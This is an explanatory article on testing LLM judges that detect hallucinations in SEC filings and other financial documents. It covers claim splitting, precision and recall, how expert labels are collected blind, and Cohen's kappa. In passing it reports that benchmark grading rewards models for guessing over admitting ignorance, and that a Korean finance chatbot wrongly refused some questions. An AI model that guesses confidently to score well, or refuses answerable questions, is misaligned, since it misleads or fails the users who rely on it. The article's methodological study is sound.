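# Expert agreement as a test of LLM judges that detect hallucinations in financial documents

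## Financial hallucinations, LLM judges and the labels they are tested against

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, which also lets it answer questions about a document. Banks, investment analysts and compliance teams use LLMs to query and summarise financial documents, especially the reports that listed companies file for investors and regulators. In the United States, the main filings are the annual Form 10-K and the quarterly Form 10-Q, which companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Some of the LLMs' answers contain *hallucinations*, which are statements that the document contradicts or does not support.

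An *LLM judge* is a language model that labels another model's output, here as supported or hallucinated. It can check an answer before a person reads it. Judges make mistakes too, so developers compare a judge's labels with those of people who have financial training. If the labels mostly agree, developers treat the judge as fit for use, but it is less clear that such agreement justifies their trust.

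### Fluent and wrong

A model can write a well-formed sentence about a company's revenue even when it has the wrong number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to grading. Most standard tests for comparing models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

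A question about a filing is easier in one respect, because the evidence can go into the prompt, but a model can still get the answer wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) lists several difficulties that filings add: retrieval from long texts, numerical reasoning, reading tables and identifying which period a number belongs to. A 10-K prints several years of results side by side, and an answer that uses a number from the wrong year can read just as well as the correct one.

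*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare estimate of how often hallucinations occur in a working service, a Korean financial chatbot. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as faulty. Domain experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which extrapolates to about 21.9% of all responses. The 224 include 32 responses that wrongly refused to answer or missed the point of the question, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 19%.

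### Four errors in one short answer

Suppose that the annual report of an invented company, Harrow Tools, contains this passage:

> Net sales for fiscal 2025 were $840 million (2024: $800 million). Cost of sales was $546 million. In the third quarter of 2025 the company closed its Leeds plant. Management believes the closure may reduce annual operating costs by up to $12 million.

An analyst asks for a summary and receives this:

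> Harrow Tools had net sales of $480 million in fiscal 2025 and a gross margin of 53.8%. It closed its Leeds plant in the second quarter of 2025, which will cut annual operating costs by $12 million.

The sales figure is wrong because two digits are swapped. The plant closed in the third quarter. Gross margin is net sales minus cost of sales, divided by net sales, so it should be (840 − 546) / 840, or 35.0%. The 53.8% comes from dividing the same $294 million by cost of sales. The last statement is too certain, since management wrote "may" and "up to".

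The first three statements contradict the source. The $12 million saving is unsupported, because the filing neither confirms it nor rules it out. A clearer example would be an added remark that the Leeds plant employed 300 people. The remark might be true, but the passage contains nothing about the plant's workforce.

A third kind of failure, copying an error from the source, falls outside the definition of hallucination. If the company had misprinted its cost of sales, an answer that copied the misprint would match the source and still be wrong. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction between faithfulness to a source and truth in *HalluLens*. In one of their examples, a document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a model that answers "Paris" from that document has hallucinated, even though the answer is true. A judge that compares answers with filings will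 pass an error copied from the filing. Finding errors in the filing itself is a separate and difficult task. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested several LLMs on more than 900 financial documents and found that they struggled, most of all in the complex cases.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether an AI tool hallucinated or copied a bad source. *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报, describes a property note published in June 2026 by the Chinese brokerage Founder Securities. The note attributed a set of housing policies to a State Council meeting on 7 June 2026. No such meeting took place that day, and the wording matched the official account of a meeting on 7 June 2024. Nobody has established the cause, though people in the industry suspect an AI tool. If the tool changed the date, it hallucinated.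 The report also raises the possibility that it copied a web page that already had the wrong date. In that case the note was faithful to its source, and a judge comparing the two would have found no discrepancy.

Authors use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination in conflicting ways. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that cannot be confirmed from the source. Bang and colleagues call both kinds intrinsic and reserve "extrinsic" for conflicts with a model's training data.

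### How a judge reaches a verdict

The simplest judge is a single prompt that contains the document, the answer and an instruction to decide whether the document supports the answer. More elaborate judges work in three steps. One example is FinGround (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which checks answers about SEC filings.

The first step splits the answer into claims. A *claim* is the smallest statement that can be checked by itself. It has to make sense in isolation, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) takes to mean naming the entities and resolving the pronouns. For example, "It closed its Leeds plant in the second quarter" becomes "Harrow Tools closed its Leeds plant in the second quarter of 2025". Language models do this well on general text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its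 authors checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that a reader could not understand without the rest of the answer.

Hedged financial prose is probably harder to split into claims. The splitting prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, contains an instruction to preserve dates, quantities and negation but omit hedges. Following that rule literally could turn a faithful sentence, "the closure may reduce costs by up to $12 million", into the claim that the closure reduces costs by $12 million. The judge would then flag an error that the splitter introduced.

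In the second step, FinGround looks for evidence by using a trained model to pair each claim with passages and table cells from the filing. For a numerical claim, it also extracts the value, unit, period and entity so that it can match them exactly. Guo and colleagues put the misalignment between claims and evidence at about 13%, and those errors carry over into the verdict. "Unsupported" means only that the retrieved passages do not support the claim. If the search finds no relevant passage, FinGround labels the claim unverifiable, even if the supporting sentence is on a page that the search missed.

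The third step is the verdict, which in FinGround is supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The *EvoTrustRAG* prompt defines "supported" strictly, as a match in entity, relation, value, polarity and time. Comparing sentences is not enough to check a ratio such as the Harrow margin, because 35.0% does not appear in the filing excerpt. FinGround picks the formula from a library of 47 templates, fetches the inputs from the tables, recalculates the result and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding.

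To get a yes/no label, Guo and colleagues count both contradicted and unverifiable claims as hallucinated, and they report the share of *claims* that fail. *EvoTrustRAG* counts *questions* whose answer contains at least one failed claim. An answer with one failed claim in four scores 25% by the first method and 100% by the second, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it uses.

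### Why the judge needs checking

Checking claims by hand works for a single memo but not for thousands of answers a day. The test set that Guo and colleagues built has 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims, or about four per answer. They plan for institutions that run 25,000 queries a day, which would produce roughly 100,000 claims at that rate. If each claim took a minute to check, a firm would need about 210 people working eight-hour days. FinGround's smaller judge costs $0.003 per query, or $75 a day.

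*Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey in which 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before it went to a client, yet 62% believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The survey covered users of Macabacus, which sells software to finance teams, so the exact percentages warrant some caution. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

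An automatic judge avoids the fatigue but misses some kinds of error. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) tested models on *PHANTOM*, a set of questions about long financial documents, and found that those without special training had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) generated wrong answers in nine categories to questions from that set and measured how many an LLM judge missed. It missed 6.8% of the numerical errors, 11.1% of the errors about time, 38.2% of the reasoning errors and 46.8% of the errors in the worst category. Surprisingly, the judge caught small edits more reliably than large rewrites. A redesigned judge raised overall accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but its prompt includes the correct answer, which isn't available for live questions.

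### Counting a judge's mistakes

A yes/no judge can produce four outcomes. It can flag a hallucinated claim (a *hit*) or pass it as supported (a *miss*), and it can flag a supported claim (a *false alarm*) or pass it (a *correct pass*). The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 claims.

| | Judge flags the claim | Judge passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is hallucinated | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
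| Claim is supported | 45 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision and recall always refer to one of the two labels, the *positive class*. Here the positive class is "hallucinated", which gives these definitions:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinated: 80 / 125, or 64%.
- *Recall* is the share of hallucinated claims that the judge flags: 80 / 100, or 80%.
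- *Specificity* is the share of supported claims that the judge leaves unflagged: 855 / 900, or 95%.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all claims that are in fact hallucinated: 100 / 1,000, or 10%.

LLM judges differ widely in how they trade precision against recall. On the balanced test set of Cho and colleagues, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 52.0%, so it flagged nearly everything. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a precision of 90.5% but missed almost four in ten hallucinations.

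Precision also depends on how common hallucinations are, even when the judge does not change. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 79.5% on that set, where half of the items are hallucinated by design, which implies a specificity of about 92%. If recall and specificity stayed the same at the 21.9% hallucination rate that Cho and colleagues estimated for the live chatbot, precision would drop to about 74%, and about a quarter of the flags would be false alarms.

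Some authors treat the other label as positive. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, mark valid outputs with a plus and errors with a minus. If "supported" were the positive class in the table above, the same judge would have a precision of 855 / 875, or 98%, and a recall of 95%. "High precision at some cost in recall" can therefore describe a judge that rarely raises a false alarm or one that rarely lets a hallucination through, depending on which label is positive, and papers do not always state this.

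### From a sample to a decision

Filling in such a table requires knowing which claims are hallucinated, but answers produced in live use aren't labelled. Developers therefore draw a sample of items and ask people with financial training to label them. An *expert label* is the verdict such a person gives without seeing the judge's. Where several experts label the same item, the developers combine their verdicts into one *consensus label*. They then measure agreement between the consensus and the judge, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Guo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 200 examples. The developers also review the items on which the judge and the experts differ, because the disagreements may be concentrated in one kind of claim or one kind of mistake. A firm needs both the agreement figure and this review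 to decide whether to deploy the judge, and the decision depends on how much a miss would harm it compared with a false alarm.

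## Collecting independent expert labels

A judge's measured agreement with experts depends a lot on how the testers choose the items and what they show the experts who label them. Two teams can test the same judge on the same filings and report quite different agreement.

### Choosing the items

The simplest sample is a random draw from the judge's normal workload. It reflects real use but contains few hallucinations. If 10% of claims are hallucinated, a random sample of 200 would include about 20 hallucinated claims. If the judge detected 16 of them, its recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good judge from a mediocre one.

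Some developers therefore draw equal numbers of items that the judge flagged and items that it passed. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a study of models that turn written instructions into diagrams of steps, used 50 of each so that a shortage of one label would not distort kappa. Such a sample gives a fair estimate of precision, but recall and specificity need correcting. Suppose a developer draws 100 flagged and 100 passed claims from the 1,000 in the earlier table of outcomes. The flagged claims will include about 64 hits and 36 false alarms, and the passed claims about 2 misses and 98 correct passes. Recall calculated directly from this sample would be 97% instead of the true 80%, and specificity would be 73% instead of 95%. The developer can correct both figures by counting each flagged claim 1.25 times and each passed claim 8.75 times.

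Labelling both groups is still worthwhile, because a judge's errors may be concentrated in one. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used a judge to sort models' descriptions of their own behaviour into "broad" and "narrow". Independent raters upheld only about 30% of the "broad" labels but changed 7 of 110 "narrow" ones.

A developer can also pick hard cases on purpose. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026), annotators who could not see any judge's labels decided whether messages written by a model were genuine follow-ups to a conversation. One sample deliberately included messages on which two judges had disagreed. On that sample, the best judge had a kappa of 0.69 with the annotators (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The same judge reached 0.77 on a sample drawn in natural proportions. Readers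 need to know how each sample was drawn before they can compare these figures with figures from elsewhere.

### Finding people who can tell

Anyone who can read a table can see that $480 million is not $840 million, but the wrong gross margin in the Harrow Tools summary is harder to catch. The 53.8% is actually the markup on cost, so a labeller who confuses markup with margin could recalculate it, get the same number and mark the claim as supported.

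Expert annotators are usually chosen for their experience. Ding, Xiao and colleagues (2026) recruited three professionals with five to ten years in equity research, regulatory compliance and corporate disclosures for *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, which introduces a test of financial AI called CNFinBench. But experienced people can still apply different standards, so it helps to have them practise on the same items. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of whether judges respond to meaningful edits in a text, three annotators with competence in the relevant field labelled practice items, discussed them and then discarded them. The researchers had also decided in advance to leave out any category of edit on which pairs of annotators agreed less than 75% of the time.

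Researchers sometimes do the labelling themselves, as two did for *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*. Because they know what the judge's instructions are meant to reward, they may agree with the judge more than an outsider would. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) includes an easy check for this. Its five annotators were four authors and one outsider, and the pairs that included the outsider agreed at least as well as the pairs of authors.

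Using a second language model in place of the expert would be even cheaper, but *A Judge Should Know What Changed* points out that the result would then measure agreement between two models, and a blind spot they share would count in the judge's favour.

### What goes on the expert's screen

Experts and the judge need the same evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models invent facts about their users, one annotator labelled 400 of roughly 144,000 claims. Like the judge, the annotator saw the known facts about the user, the task and a single claim. The annotator could not see the judge's label or reasoning, or the name of the model that wrote the claim. The researchers also shuffled the items so that their order gave no clues.

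For financial documents, the evidence given to the expert determines which steps the test covers. If the expert reads only the passages that the search step found, the labels test the judge's verdict but not the search. If the expert has the whole filing, they will mark a claim as supported even when the search missed the supporting page, and the judge's "unverifiable" verdict will then count as an error. Either choice is defensible, but using the whole filing comes closer to measuring what a compliance team needs to know.

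Hiding the judge's verdict from the experts probably matters most, because people who see a proposed answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it (*anchoring*). For example, an expert checking the claim that the Harrow plant closure "could save up to $12 million a year" against the filing has to decide whether "could save" is a fair rendering of "may reduce". If the expert also sees the judge's verdict, "supported", with a plausible reason, they can agree just by finding nothing wrong with it. Experts who see the verdict will therefore agree with the judge more often, but the extra agreement isn't evidence that the judge is accurate.

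Researchers sometimes knowingly accept this to save time. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of AI assistants for detecting anomalies, acknowledges that blind scoring minimises anchoring but rejects it as too laborious, because each expert would have had to give five related scores per answer. Instead, its five experts saw the score and explanation that the judge, GPT-5, had given to each of 370 answers, and replied "agree" or "disagree". To guard against anchoring, the researchers chose experts who had not helped to check the test's questions and reference answers. This stops experts from defending their own earlier work, but it doesn't prevent the judge's score from anchoring them.

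### Working separately

Experts should not see one another's labels. Agreement between experts shows how clearly the labelling rule decides the cases, but only if nobody has copied a colleague or deferred to one.

Having everyone label everything is expensive, so many studies have two people label a small shared batch and then divide the rest. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, the two annotators agreed on 20 of the 22 shared items (91%), but with so few items the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), which checked whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers, used a shared batch of 49 claims and then treated a single person's label as the truth for the rest.

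This became a problem when one of the judges, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted. The researchers attribute this to the model applying a stricter standard to overstatement. They may well be right, but where only one person has labelled a claim, nobody can tell whether a second annotator would have flagged it too.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* used three annotators, who each labelled every item. The original plan was to use two and call on a third to settle disagreements. The extra labels made it possible to distinguish systematic disagreement, such as one annotator being stricter throughout, from occasional slips.

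### One claim or a whole answer

Labels on whole answers can make a judge look better than it is, and they don't show which kinds of claim it gets wrong. Suppose an expert and a judge both label the Harrow summary as hallucinated, but the expert objects to the sales figure and accepts the closing date, while the judge does the reverse. Their labels match even though they disagree about both claims.

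Claim labels also have drawbacks. Claims from one answer are not independent, because a model that reads the wrong column of a table may get four figures wrong at once, so 200 claims from 50 answers contain less information than 200 claims from 200 answers. And if a language model splits the answers into claims before the experts see them, the labels can't reveal its splitting mistakes.

Finer categories also reduce agreement between annotators. When Guo and colleagues tried sorting financial claims into 12 types, kappa fell below 0.70. They settled on six types, including numerical, temporal and computational claims.

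### Turning several labels into one

A majority vote among three experts always settles a yes/no label, but the experts can split three ways when there are three possible verdicts, such as supported, contradicted and unverifiable. Researchers then need another rule, and many hold a discussion. For *FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that help to write financial research reports, two experts checked all 4,800 items before release. They agreed on 4,624, and the research team went through the other 176 with them one by one. Discussion catches oversights, but experts may also defer to a confident or senior colleague. Researchers must therefore calculate inter-expert agreement from the labels given before the discussion, as *FinReasoning* did.

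A subtler problem arises when researchers re-examine only the items on which the human and the judge disagree. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) did this in *Refusing the Impossible*, a study of hallucinated computer code. They labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then resolved every disagreement by rechecking the text and the labelling rules. They calculated the reported kappa of 0.91 from the revised labels.

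Having labellers re-examine only the items on which they disagree with the judge can raise agreement but never lower it. Suppose a labeller and a judge differ on 20 of 200 items and make the same mistake on 10 others. If the labeller reviews the 20 and sides with the judge on 8, agreement rises from 90% to 94%. Some of that increase may be deserved, because labellers make mistakes. But the 10 shared mistakes stay in the answer key because nobody rechecks the items on which the two agree. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by also reporting agreement before the review, or by re-examining a random sample of the items on which the two agreed.

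Combining labels also raises agreement with the judge by removing some of the experts' mistakes. Suppose each of three experts gives the right yes/no verdict 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 82% of items. The majority verdict is right 97% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two experts err together. A judge that is also right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are also independent, will agree with the majority on 88% of items, although it is no better than any of the experts. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* offers this explanation for its own finding that a judge agreed better with averaged human ratings than the raters did with one another. To test whether a judge is as good as an expert, researchers would have to compare it with each expert separately, or compare each expert with the consensus of the others.

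### FinGround's two rounds of labelling

Guo and colleagues' test set, FinHalu, contains 1,200 answers, each with its question and the evidence for checking it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, generated the answers. The questions come from 87 SEC filings, none of which were used to train FinGround's own small judge, which was trained on 142 other filings. Three financial experts labelled the 4,847 claims in the answers, and their agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.83. They did this before the researchers had finalised the six claim types, so the types could not influence the verdicts.

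In a second round, three financial experts independently labelled 200 FinHalu examples without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Their consensus matched GPT-4o's verdict 94.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. This design is better than several others in finance on blinding, which matters most.

Guo and colleagues also do not give the experts' credentials or explain how they chose the 200 examples and combined three labels into a consensus. The figure of 0.87 is a fair estimate for FinHalu as a whole if the examples were chosen at random, but too high if they were clear-cut cases. It is unclear whether the same three people took part in both rounds. If they did, some of them may have remembered items from the first.

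It is also unclear what an "example" is. If the experts had judged every claim in 200 answers, they would have given about 800 verdicts, and 94.1% agreement would leave nearly 50 disagreements. The researchers count 12, so the experts probably gave 200 verdicts in total, either on single claims or on whole answers.

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.87 is higher than the 0.83 among the experts, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o is more reliable than a typical expert. The 0.87 measures agreement with a consensus, which has fewer random errors than a single expert's labels, and the two figures cover different sets of items.

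The sample also provides little information about answers from other companies' models. Guo and colleagues' small judge was three to four points less accurate on answers by Meta's Llama-3-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Did the teacher mark the test?

Guo and colleagues had reason to want human labels because the small judge, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 3,200 examples that GPT-4o had labelled. If GPT-4o's labels also served as the answer key in the test, the small judge would get credit for copying GPT-4o's mistakes. For example, if GPT-4o wrongly flagged every faithful paraphrase of "may", the small judge would learn to do the same, and the answer key would mark it correct each time.

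Guo and colleagues conclude from two similar F1 scores that circularity did not inflate the result. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. The small judge scored 91.4 (±1.2) "against GPT-4o" and 90.8 (±2.1) against the experts' labels on the 200 examples.

But the researchers describe the 91.4 in two ways. They report it as a score "against GPT-4o" and also as the small judge's score in the main results on FinHalu, a test set they elsewhere describe as labelled by experts. GPT-4o scored an F1 of 95.0 in the same results. If its own labels had been the answer key, it would have scored 100, unless the researchers compared two separate runs of the model. The main results therefore most likely use the experts' labels, and "against GPT-4o" looks like a mistake.

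If the 91.4 measures agreement with GPT-4o, the small judge scores about as well against the experts' labels as against its teacher's, so copied mistakes can't account for much of its score. Given the margins of error, they could still inflate it by up to about three points. A cleaner test would score the small judge against both sets of labels on the same 200 examples.

If the 91.4 measures agreement with the experts who labelled FinHalu, both scores rest on expert labels, and their closeness shows that two rounds of expert labelling gave similar results. It has no bearing on circularity, because neither score uses GPT-4o's labels. There would also be little circularity to rule out if the first round of experts worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, but Guo and colleagues state this only for the second round. On this reading, it is odd that they collected new expert labels for 200 examples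 that already had some.

Whichever reading is right, the 90.8 is useful because it compares the small judge directly with blind expert labels. It may matter more to a firm than the kappa of 0.87, which describes GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues propose to deploy the small judge, and GPT-4o costs almost 16 times as much per query.

### When the agreement is among the experts

Ding and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.74 as "Expert-LLM agreement", but their appendix describes it as agreement between experts. The three professionals reviewed a 10% sample of outputs from 21 tasks that language models had judged, and the researchers averaged the kappa over pairs of professionals. They report a range of 0.64 to 0.84, although individual entries in their results go down to 0.58 and the average over the 21 tasks is closer to 0.72.

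Agreement of this kind shows that the experts shared a standard, but not that the judge met it. If three experts agreed on exactly which of a judge's verdicts were wrong, their kappa would be 1 even if half of the verdicts were wrong. The results list a separate kappa for each of four judge models, so the experts presumably saw and rated the judges' verdicts, but Ding and colleagues do not state this.

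Zhu and colleagues describe more clearly what the experts saw. Two experts with five to ten years in investment analysis and report writing received the question, the reference answer, the model's answer, the scoring rules and the judge's output, and marked the judge's output as valid or invalid. The researchers refer to "expert blind reviews", but the experts saw the judge's output, so they were at most blind to each other's labels. The kappas, 0.79 for finding and correcting errors and 0.76 for in-depth analysis, again measure agreement between the two experts.

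The study's closest measure of judge-expert agreement is the share of outputs that the experts marked as valid, about 93% for the first task and 86% for the second. Both shares are probably higher than blind labelling would have produced. An output counted as valid if it was "broadly consistent" with the rules and the expert's own view, which leaves room for small errors. The workload probably also encouraged experts to accept verdicts that looked reasonable, since reviewing all 11,400 outputs at two minutes each would take each expert 380 hours.

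Because the experts reviewed the judge's output, they could reject a correct score that came with a bad explanation, which blind labels can't detect. A firm could collect independent labels and still check for bad explanations by having experts record their own verdicts before they read the judge's.

### Fitting a judge to the experts

In *SECQUE*, Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues (2025) compared a judge with experts on a test of 565 questions about SEC filings. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each whole answer with an expert's reference answer and scored it 0 (incorrect), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (correct). Because its scores varied slightly between runs, they ran it five times and added up the scores.

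Financial experts independently scored 124 answers on the same scale. The answers came from 62 questions that the researchers had picked because several automated judges scored them differently. If the experts gave both 1s and 2s, the final score was 2, since an analyst could accept such an answer. If they gave both 0s and 1s, it was 0. In four cases the experts' scores ranged from 0 to 2, and the final score was 1.

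The researchers then chose the cut-offs that made the judge best match these final scores. A total of 6 or more became a 2, and a total below 4 became a 0. With these cut-offs, the judge had an F1 of 0.85, a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.80. The positive class is "fully correct", so about one in ten of the answers that the judge accepted as correct were not fully correct according to the experts.

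The best cut-off resembles the rule for merging the experts' scores. With this cut-off, one 2 and four 1s are enough for the judge to award a 2, just as a mix of 1s and 2s from the experts was merged into a 2. A stricter merging rule might well have led to a stricter judge, so the choice of rule affected the judge as well as the test.

Choosing contested questions lowers the result, so Ben Yoash and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. Setting the cut-offs on the same 124 answers used for the final score raises the result, but probably not by much, because a single call to GPT-4o, which has no cut-offs to adjust, already had an F1 of 0.82.

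Of the five sets of financial labels below, only the second and the last compare a judge with experts.

| Study | Labellers | Blind to the judge? | Unit | Whose agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, all of FinHalu | Three financial experts | Not stated | Claim | Among experts: kappa 0.83 |
| Guo and colleagues, 200 examples | Three financial experts | Yes | Claim or answer, not stated | Consensus and GPT-4o: kappa 0.87 |
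| Ding and colleagues | Three professionals, 5–10 years' experience | Not stated, probably no | Judged output | Among experts: kappa 0.58–0.84 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Two experts, 5–10 years' experience | No | Judge's output | Between experts: kappa 0.79 and 0.76 |
| Ben Yoash and colleagues | Financial experts, number not stated | Not stated, probably yes | Whole answer | Merged expert score and judge: F1 0.85 |

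## Computing agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare a judge with experts is to calculate the share of items they label the same way. Guo and colleagues report a share of 94.1% for GPT-4o. Some labels would match even if the judge and the experts both labelled at random, and Cohen's kappa corrects for these chance matches.

### Observed and chance agreement

*Observed agreement* is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. *Chance agreement* is the share expected to match if each rater used each label the same number of times but assigned the labels at random.

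In a medical example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, panel members judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate, and pairs of members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. Two reviewers who each called a random 80% of cases "appropriate" would agree on 68% of them, with both choosing "appropriate" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and "inappropriate" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The pair that agreed on 60% may therefore have done worse than chance, but we can't tell without knowing how often each reviewer chose "appropriate".

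The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. If p_o is observed agreement and p_e is chance agreement, then:

> kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The numerator is how far the two raters' agreement exceeds the level expected by chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed that level. Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on everything, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

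For a yes/no judge, both quantities come from a two-by-two table:

| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: hallucinated | a | b |
| Experts: supported | c | d |

With n items in total, observed agreement is (a + d) / n. The experts label a share (a + b) / n as hallucinated, and the judge labels a share (a + c) / n. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, the share that both called hallucinated would be the product of those two shares. The same reasoning applies to "supported", so:

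> p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

If the experts' labels decide which claims are hallucinated, the earlier invented table of 1,000 claims for precision and recall has a = 80, b = 20, c = 45 and d = 855. Observed agreement is 93.5%. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875, or 80%. Kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 0.675. The judge in this table matches the experts almost as often as GPT-4o does in FinGround, but its kappa is much lower than GPT-4o's 0.87 because hallucinations are rare in the table, which raises chance agreement.

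### Working backwards from 0.87

Guo and colleagues do not publish the two-by-two table behind their kappa, but their figures allow a rough reconstruction. They count 12 disagreements in 200 examples, so p_o is 188 / 200, or 0.94. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

> p_e = (p_o − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.54

Suppose the verdicts were yes/no and the experts and GPT-4o flagged the same share of examples, q. Chance agreement is then q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.54 when q is about 36% or 64%, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. The 36% solution corresponds to this table:

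| Reconstruction, not published data | GPT-4o: hallucinated | GPT-4o: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: hallucinated | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Experts: supported | 6 | 122 | 128 |
| Total | 72 | 128 | 200 |

Rounding alone makes the lower solution uncertain, because any kappa from 0.865 to 0.875 would appear as 0.87, and the lower solution varies from 33% to 40% across that range. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 188 out of 200 is 94.0%, not 94.1%. Twelve disagreements among 202 to 205 examples would give 94.1%, but the difference hardly affects the result.

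Assuming equal totals splits the 12 disagreements evenly. The real split is probably uneven, because Guo and colleagues describe GPT-4o as favoring one verdict in doubtful cases. But kappa would still round to 0.87 if all 12 disagreements went the same way, so we can't infer the real split from it.

The assumption of yes/no verdicts matters more. If the raters chose between supported, contradicted and unverifiable, a sample with 70% supported and 15% in each of the other two categories would also produce a kappa of 0.87, and about 30% of the examples would be hallucinated.

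Even 30% is high for single claims. Guo and colleagues report hallucination rates for four of their six claim types, including the lowest (8.3%, for regulatory claims) and the highest (28.4%, for computational claims). Given how common each type is, the overall rate on FinHalu must be between about 17% and 24%. The 200 examples may have had a higher hallucination rate than the rest of the test set, or each example may have been a whole answer, which counts as hallucinated if any of its claims is. If each claim had an independent 20% chance of being hallucinated, 59% of answers with four claims would contain at least one hallucination. The share would be lower if hallucinations clustered in the same answers. A rate of either 36% or 64% could therefore be consistent with examples that were whole answers.

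### The margin of error

A kappa from 200 examples is an estimate, and another 200 would give a somewhat different figure. Cohen's 1960 paper includes a simple formula for the standard error:

> SE = √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e) = √(0.94 × 0.06 / 200) / 0.46 ≈ 0.036

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives roughly 0.80 to 0.94. Halving its width would take 800 examples.

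Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) showed in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that the simple formula is based on contradictory assumptions and tends to overstate the standard error. In their example of 200 cases sorted into three categories, the corrected formula makes the confidence interval about 13% narrower. But for the reconstructed FinGround table, the two formulas give the same result to three decimal places.

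Both formulas assume that the items are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. Suppose the 200 examples were claims from 50 answers, four from each, and the correlation between errors in the same answer was 0.3. The variance would be 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 0.77 to 0.97. Using only one claim from each answer avoids this correlation, although answers about the same filing may still share some difficulties.

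Researchers who have the raw labels can use a *cluster bootstrap* to account for labels that are not independent. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to test a judge that checked proposed scientific laws against a list of requirements. The sample had 892 checks of 135 proposed laws. The bootstrap draws 135 laws at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the checks for each one, and recalculates kappa. Repeating this many times shows how much kappa varies. The judge's kappa was 0.82 ± 0.05. Treating the 892 checks as independent would have given about ± 0.04.

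### More than two raters or two labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. It suits the comparison between GPT-4o and the experts' consensus because the consensus counts as a single rater. Measuring agreement within a panel of three experts requires a different measure.

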